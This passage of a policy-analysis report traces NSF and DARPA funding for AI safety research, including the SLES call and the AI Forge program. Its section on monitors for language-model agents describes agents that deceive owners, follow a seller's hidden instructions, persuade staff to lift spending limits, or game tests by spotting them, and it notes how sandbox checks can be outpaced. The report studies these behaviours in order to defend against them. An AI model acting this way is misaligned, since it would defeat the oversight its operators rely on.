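All three methods need a way to measure the system's current state, an agreed set of safe states and a model of how each command changes the state. A car on a dry road meets these conditions fairly well. The methods also work outside vehicles. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3 on networks that predict voltages in a small model of a power grid. The safe set is a range of acceptable voltages, and engineers know the physics even though a network replaces the usual calculation.

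Camera images are a much harder case because a pedestrian detector's input depends on light, clothing, weather and many other factors, and no equation predicts the next image. Exact reachability analysis is also too slow for large vision networks.

NNV3 offers a statistical alternative. It runs the network on random inputs from a given set and calculates a region that contains nearly all of the outputs. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on a small object detector, allowing each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. They used 9,230 samples per property to get at least 99.9 percent confidence that the region covers at least 99.9 percent of outputs. The sample has to be this large because, if the region missed one output in 1,000, an average of about nine samples would fall outside it, and the chance of no more than one doing so would be about 0.1 percent.

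The analysis took about two minutes for each of three properties, and all three held. But the result applies only to inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the sample. Fog could change the images in ways the sample did not include, and an attacker would look for the rare inputs that the region leaves out. The method extends the analysis to larger networks but does not solve distribution shift or adversarial examples.

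Run-time monitoring looks more promising here because a system may be able to detect an unfamiliar situation without interpreting it correctly. For example, a car that can't interpret an image in fog can still detect the fog and slow down. The monitor can make mistakes too, but its task is easier than the detector's. The later VeHICaL slide lists research on learning and monitoring a car's "operational design domain," the conditions its designers intended it to handle.

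### Monitors and fallbacks for language-model agents

The strongest argument for using these ideas with language-model agents is that a filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the controller's intentions. Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies and sets a limit of $500 a day. Ordinary software outside the model can calculate:

h = 500 − amount spent today

It then blocks any purchase larger than h. The limit holds even if the model makes an arithmetic mistake, is tricked by a dishonest seller's hidden instructions, or tries to deceive its owner. Few other methods from these programs offer any protection against deception by the model, which falls under the narrow definition of safety-relevant work.

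The example works because the state is one number, everyone agrees on the safe set, and doing nothing is a harmless fallback. Much of what an agent does has none of these features. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and then emails an outside accountant. Each action may be fine on its own but unsafe together, so the state has to include what the agent has already read. A filter that blocks all outside email after the agent opens a confidential file would also stop the agent from sending the accountant figures the owner wanted to share.

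The safe set is even harder to define, because whether an email is misleading depends on what its reader already knows, and two sensible managers might disagree about it. Seshia and colleagues called writing exact specifications for learned components hard, "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test." Their advice to specify the whole system helps with a car, because distance is a good measure of safety, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the honesty of an email. A second language model could judge each email, but the filter would then depend on a learned measurement with no known maximum error, as with the pedestrian detector.

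Fallbacks can also fail. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, it might leave both unusable. Engineers can often solve this by keeping a copy and undoing the change, but they can't take back an email that its recipient has already read.

Reachability analysis is even further from being useful for these agents. NNV3 does not yet support models that use their own output as the next input, or attention, a central part of most language models. The developers have started work on transformers, but even with a tool that could handle them, someone would still have to define the unsafe states.

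Monitors and fallbacks are therefore most useful for agent actions that software can count and reverse, such as payments, file changes and account access. Even for these, the filter has to control every way the agent can act. A cruise controller can affect the car only through its commands, but a language model could also persuade an employee to raise the spending limit.

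## What a separate AI safety call added

NSF published its first call devoted to AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES, NSF 23-562), in February 2023. NSF planned to spend $20 million on it over two rounds, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. A "Foundation" project could receive up to $800,000 over three years. A "Synergy" project could receive up to $1.5 million over four years but had to include experiments on a real system. NSF expected to make about nine awards per round, and the first round funded eleven projects for a total of $10.9 million. The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

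SLES is a useful test of the relabeling, security and workforce views because NSF had to write down what it would accept as safety research and then choose whom to fund.

### What applicants had to promise

Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. For a team working on the hospital network that misses tumors after a change of scanner, improving accuracy would not be enough. The team would also have to specify which scanners and patients its guarantee covers and show that these conditions are realistic.

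CPS teams already analyzed complete systems, but only those with a physical component. SLES also covered medicine, finance and criminal justice, and unlike FMitF it accepted careful experiments in place of proofs. A team could now propose a study of distribution shift that didn't involve an attacker, a physical system or a formal proof.

NSF also doubted the standard way of evaluating a model, which is to count its errors on a fixed set of test examples. A pedestrian detector with a true error rate of 3 in 10,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors on 10,000 test images, even if the images were a fair sample of what the car will see. If it processed ten images a second, it would make a mistake about every five and a half minutes. And if all the test images came from sunny days, the score would be very little evidence of how well the detector works in snow.

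NSF warned that proving a learned component safe for every possible input may be impossible, and suggested systematic tests in environments that are realistic but "appropriately pessimistic." The VeHICaL team did something similar with CPS funding when it searched simulated traffic scenes for failures.

The biggest difference from SaTC is that SLES excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Most SaTC projects on adversarial examples therefore would not have qualified for SLES as written, even though NSF counted robustness as part of safety. A team could sometimes keep its mathematics and study bad weather instead of an attacker, but a project on deliberately poisoned training data is hard to rewrite that way.

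The exclusion supports the security view, though perhaps less than it seems to, because NSF often sends a subject to whichever program already covers it, as FMitF did with defenses against specific attacks. NSF may have wanted only to avoid paying for the same research twice.

In the call, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviors that developers must prevent. This phrase comes close to the narrow definition of safety-relevant work, and it describes the cleaning robot that switches off its own camera. Research on that problem did not fit naturally into any of the core programs. NSF also invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic to find behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

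### The first eleven projects

NSF described each first-round project in a sentence or two. The table matches the projects with the closest earlier research, judging by their methods.

| Universities | Project | Closest earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, South Carolina | controllers that adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles | the Simplex backup controller |
| Virginia | rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail | VeHICaL's testing tools (CPS) |
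| Nebraska, Augusta | safety assessment of autonomous systems | NNV and quantitative verification (FMitF) |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | weighing the risk of exploring against the value of new data | a CPS grant to the same lead |
| Princeton | a monitor that steps in when a robot is about to act unsafely | safety filters and VeHICaL's run-time checks (CPS) |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | power systems under distribution shift | control of physical systems (CPS) |
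| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | reinforcement learning that accounts for rare outcomes | safe exploration |
| Pennsylvania | reinforcement learning with precise safety guarantees | formal methods and control |
| Wisconsin | detecting data unlike the training data | a Robust Intelligence grant to the same lead |
| UCLA, Illinois | checking and limiting what generative models produce | neural network verification |
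| Harvard | checks and fail-safes for generative AI | no close match |

The first eight of the eleven in the table could plausibly have gone to CPS or FMitF with some changes. The Illinois team even named its system "Data-enabled Simplex."

The Michigan project shows how an SLES project could still differ from older work. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and it usually picks the action with the best average result. Suppose one delivery route always takes a robot 20 minutes, while another takes 15 minutes but ends in a five-hour breakdown once in 1,000 trips. The second route averages about 15.3 minutes, so the robot chooses it. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole range of outcomes, which lets a designer make the robot avoid even a small chance of disaster. NSF asked applicants to consider such rare, severe outcomes, which it called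 "tail-risks."

Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois, deal mainly with generative AI. The Harvard team planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior, in both the near and the long term. These two projects are the most likely to meet the narrow definition, though neither summary mentions deception. Two average awards would total about $2 million of the $10.9 million, so the first round shifted NSF's funding only slightly toward research on severe failures of advanced AI.

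### Whether the same researchers came back

At least one of the eleven leads had already held a grant from a core program. Nikolai Matni, who leads the SLES project at Pennsylvania and Berkeley according to Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, also leads a CPS Medium project whose award number dates it to around fiscal year 2020. *Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis, 2024) describes the CPS project as a study of what happens when safety-critical machines rely on rich sensors such as cameras. The SLES team studies a different problem, how much risk a machine should take to collect new data, but both projects combine control theory with machine learning, and George Pappas works on both.

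Sharon Li of Wisconsin had a grant on nearly the same subject from outside the core programs. UW–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023) credits Robust Intelligence with funding "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild." Her SLES project shares its title with Li and Zhu's *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (2025), which illustrates the problem with a driving model that labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95 percent confidence and concludes that it is safe to keep driving. Li and Zhu plan to extend the research to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots.

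A third link supports the workforce view. Dung Tran of Nebraska and Weiming Xiang of Augusta attended the SLES grantees' meeting in 2025 and probably lead the project at those universities. Tran appears to be the first author of the 2020 NNV paper, which FMitF helped fund. If so, FMitF funded some of the early work of a researcher who later won money from the dedicated safety call.

One lead out of eleven is a minimum. NSF's announcement names universities but not researchers, so a full count would require identifying every lead and co-lead and searching NSF's award database for each. The real number is probably much higher. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of that grantees' meeting, which Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, describes most SLES investigators as having roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, the main subjects of CPS and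 FMitF.

The subject of SLES was also familiar within NSF. *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* (Sznaier, 2021), a CPS project presented by June 2021, had almost the same name as the later call. According to its abstract on CPS-VO, Mario Sznaier wanted to build machines that can adapt to situations they have never encountered and still meet verified safety requirements. A few months before the SLES call, NSF held a two-day meeting on safe and trusted AI, mainly from the viewpoint of formal methods. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022) lists Pavithra Prabhakar, a program manager for Software and Hardware Foundations, as the speaker on the meeting's goals. She became one of the four program officers for SLES.

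Comparing only abstracts could obscure this continuity. A second-round project at Cornell and Georgia Tech began in October 2024, and its abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats the call's sentence about fixed test sets almost word for word. But *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) proposes monitors for unsafe behavior and learning methods guaranteed to settle within a time chosen in advance, both typical goals in control engineering.

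This evidence favors the relabeling view for CPS and FMitF if "safety" has the middle definition. It supports that view much less for SaTC, whose main subject NSF left out of the AI safety call.

The wording of the call may have favored control engineers, who are used to stating a property together with the assumptions behind it. A researcher studying whether a language model deceives the people who rate it would struggle to write an exact safety guarantee for the whole system. Without seeing the rejected proposals, outsiders can't tell whether such researchers were rejected or never applied.

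The organizers of the 2025 meeting seem to have seen a gap, since they invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models, two areas they considered critical to AI safety. *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the announcement from the host, ASSET Center, describes the aim as covering safety as AI researchers study it "to broaden the scope of SLES." After two rounds of awards, the people closest to the program still thought it needed broadening, which supports the security view.

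### Whether the research depended on NSF

Even if the core programs funded safety research, other funders might have paid for it without them. Bosch supported the work on randomized smoothing and Intel supported Reluplex, both without NSF. NSF shared the cost of the work on adversarial training with Google and the cost of the verifier NNV with the military.

DARPA also had two programs that overlapped with NSF's, and both began before SLES. Assured Autonomy covered safety guarantees for vehicles and other machines with learned components, much like the CPS projects. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) covered defenses against adversarial examples, much like the SaTC projects. At NSF's 2022 meeting, the DARPA office director Kathleen Fisher argued for such research on military grounds, saying that a wrong decision based on AI could be catastrophic and that the opponents are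 states with large resources.

Defense money alone might therefore have paid for NNV. But an acknowledgment doesn't show how much each funder paid or for what. One grant may have covered a student for three years and another a few months of computing. DARPA also sets the goals of its programs, while an NSF applicant can propose a problem the agency hasn't thought of.

*Science of Safe AI* argues that safety is "less of a priority for the AI industry" because its value is hard to turn into money, and that government should therefore fund it at universities. Companies do sometimes pay for basic safety research, as Bosch and Intel did, and those that sell parts for cars or aircraft have an obvious reason to. The argument for public funding is stronger for a problem such as a hospital's change of scanner, where the patient bears most of the harm from a missed tumor.

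Private foundations now fund this work too. Schmidt Sciences lists Sharon Li in its Science of Trustworthy AI program, so at least three programs, two of them at NSF, have supported her. If one of them had turned her down, she might have hired fewer students but would probably have continued the research. Across the field, NSF's money probably affected how much work was done and how many people were trained more than which ideas appeared.

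### Separate calls and standing programs

A dedicated call has three main advantages. First, it shows researchers that an agency wants work on a subject. NSF's director said that the SLES awards sent "a clear message to the AI research community." Second, it lets program officers choose reviewers and criteria for that subject. SLES reviewers had to judge each team's safety plan and how the team would validate it, in addition to NSF's two usual criteria. Third, it reserves money for the subject. In SaTC, a proposal on distribution shift would have to compete with excellent proposals on cryptography, which a panel of security experts might reasonably prefer.

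A dedicated call can also attract outside donors. Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures could observe the SLES reviews, but NSF alone made the decisions, and the donors' employees could not take part in any proposal. These rules limited the donors' influence over individual awards, although the call's subject already gave them much of what they wanted.

However, SLES was a much weaker signal because it stopped after two deadlines. Someone who started a doctorate in 2023 because of SLES could finish it and find no such program to apply to. A dedicated call also has to limit its scope, which will exclude some important work. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a CAREER project, led by Fanxin Kong, on attacks against machines that use safe reinforcement learning. SLES covered only accidental failures, although a robot that hits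 someone does the same harm when an attack caused its controller to fail.

Standing programs are better than a separate call at accepting proposals that nobody foresaw. SaTC funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning before its calls named attacks on learned models, and it later funded a project on prompt injection. Standing programs also last longer. AUTMN Lab's *Uncertainty-Aware Monitoring of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a small CPS grant for checking the safety of self-driving cars, factory robots and medical tools. The grant was expected to start in January 2026, two years after the last SLES deadline.

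Still, no NSF program is permanent. AI Analytics' *Abstraction Refinement-guided Program Synthesis for Verifiable Robot Learning* records an FMitF grant to Rutgers, number 2525293, for robot programs that people can verify before use, but the program has stopped taking proposals. NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. Staff losses particularly affect new subjects, because an unusual proposal, such as ThanhVu Nguyen's on neural network verification, often needs an experienced program officer to find a place for it.

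A separate call is most useful for subjects that no standing program covers, such as AI systems with badly chosen goals. NSF spent most of the first SLES round on subjects that standing programs already covered, such as safe control, where a separate call was least needed.

### AI Forge

NSF's newest separate program in this area is AI Forge, which it announced with DARPA in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST, is also involved. The idea came from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. NSF counts 15 research challenges under those three headings, and representatives of AI companies and of defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges.

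These challenges are closer to the narrow definition than most of the first SLES projects were. AI control means making systems reliably do what people intend. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) asks for "sandboxes," restricted environments that limit an AI agent's actions. It tells their designers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, partly because an agent's learned goals can differ from its operator's. It also asks for tests that a capable agent can't game by recognizing that it is being tested.

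DARPA accepts that a sandbox can't check every action in time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each check takes five seconds, checking one hour's actions would take about 83 minutes. One proposed remedy is to make only high-stakes actions wait for approval. If those were 2 percent of the total, their checks would take under two minutes, and other software could review the rest later. Deciding in advance which actions are high-stakes is hard, since a harmless-looking file transfer may be the first step of a leak.

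AI Forge differs from SLES in other ways too:

| | SLES | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | $20 million | $40 million |
| Largest project | $1.5 million | $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Length of a project | up to 3 or 4 years | 12 months |
| Who recommends or selects projects | NSF staff, with outside reviewers | a governing council |
| Research on attackers | excluded | one of the main areas |
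| Applications | broad, including medicine and finance | national security |

The $40 million figure comes from a US government press release, copied by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, that does not break the sum down by year or agency. Project sizes may also change. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA's program manager, Marge (2026), gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more.

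Universities showed a lot of interest in the program. DARPA's web page for it, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses to the first request for information. But each university may submit only one short proposal per cycle, on one challenge, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the program's website. A university with several good teams therefore has to choose between them before any outside expert sees their ideas. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project.

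In return, teams get access to advanced models and large amounts of computing that few academic groups could afford. They are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so researchers outside defense could use them. GovSignals' page lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet, so there are no results to compare with those of SLES.

DARPA plans to revise the research agenda every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, with a new heading for AI assurance. One is how people can keep control of AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. Frequent updates make sense for such fast-moving technology, but they suit established teams better than students. A doctorate usually takes about five years, so a student on a 12-month project would need several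 more grants to finish.
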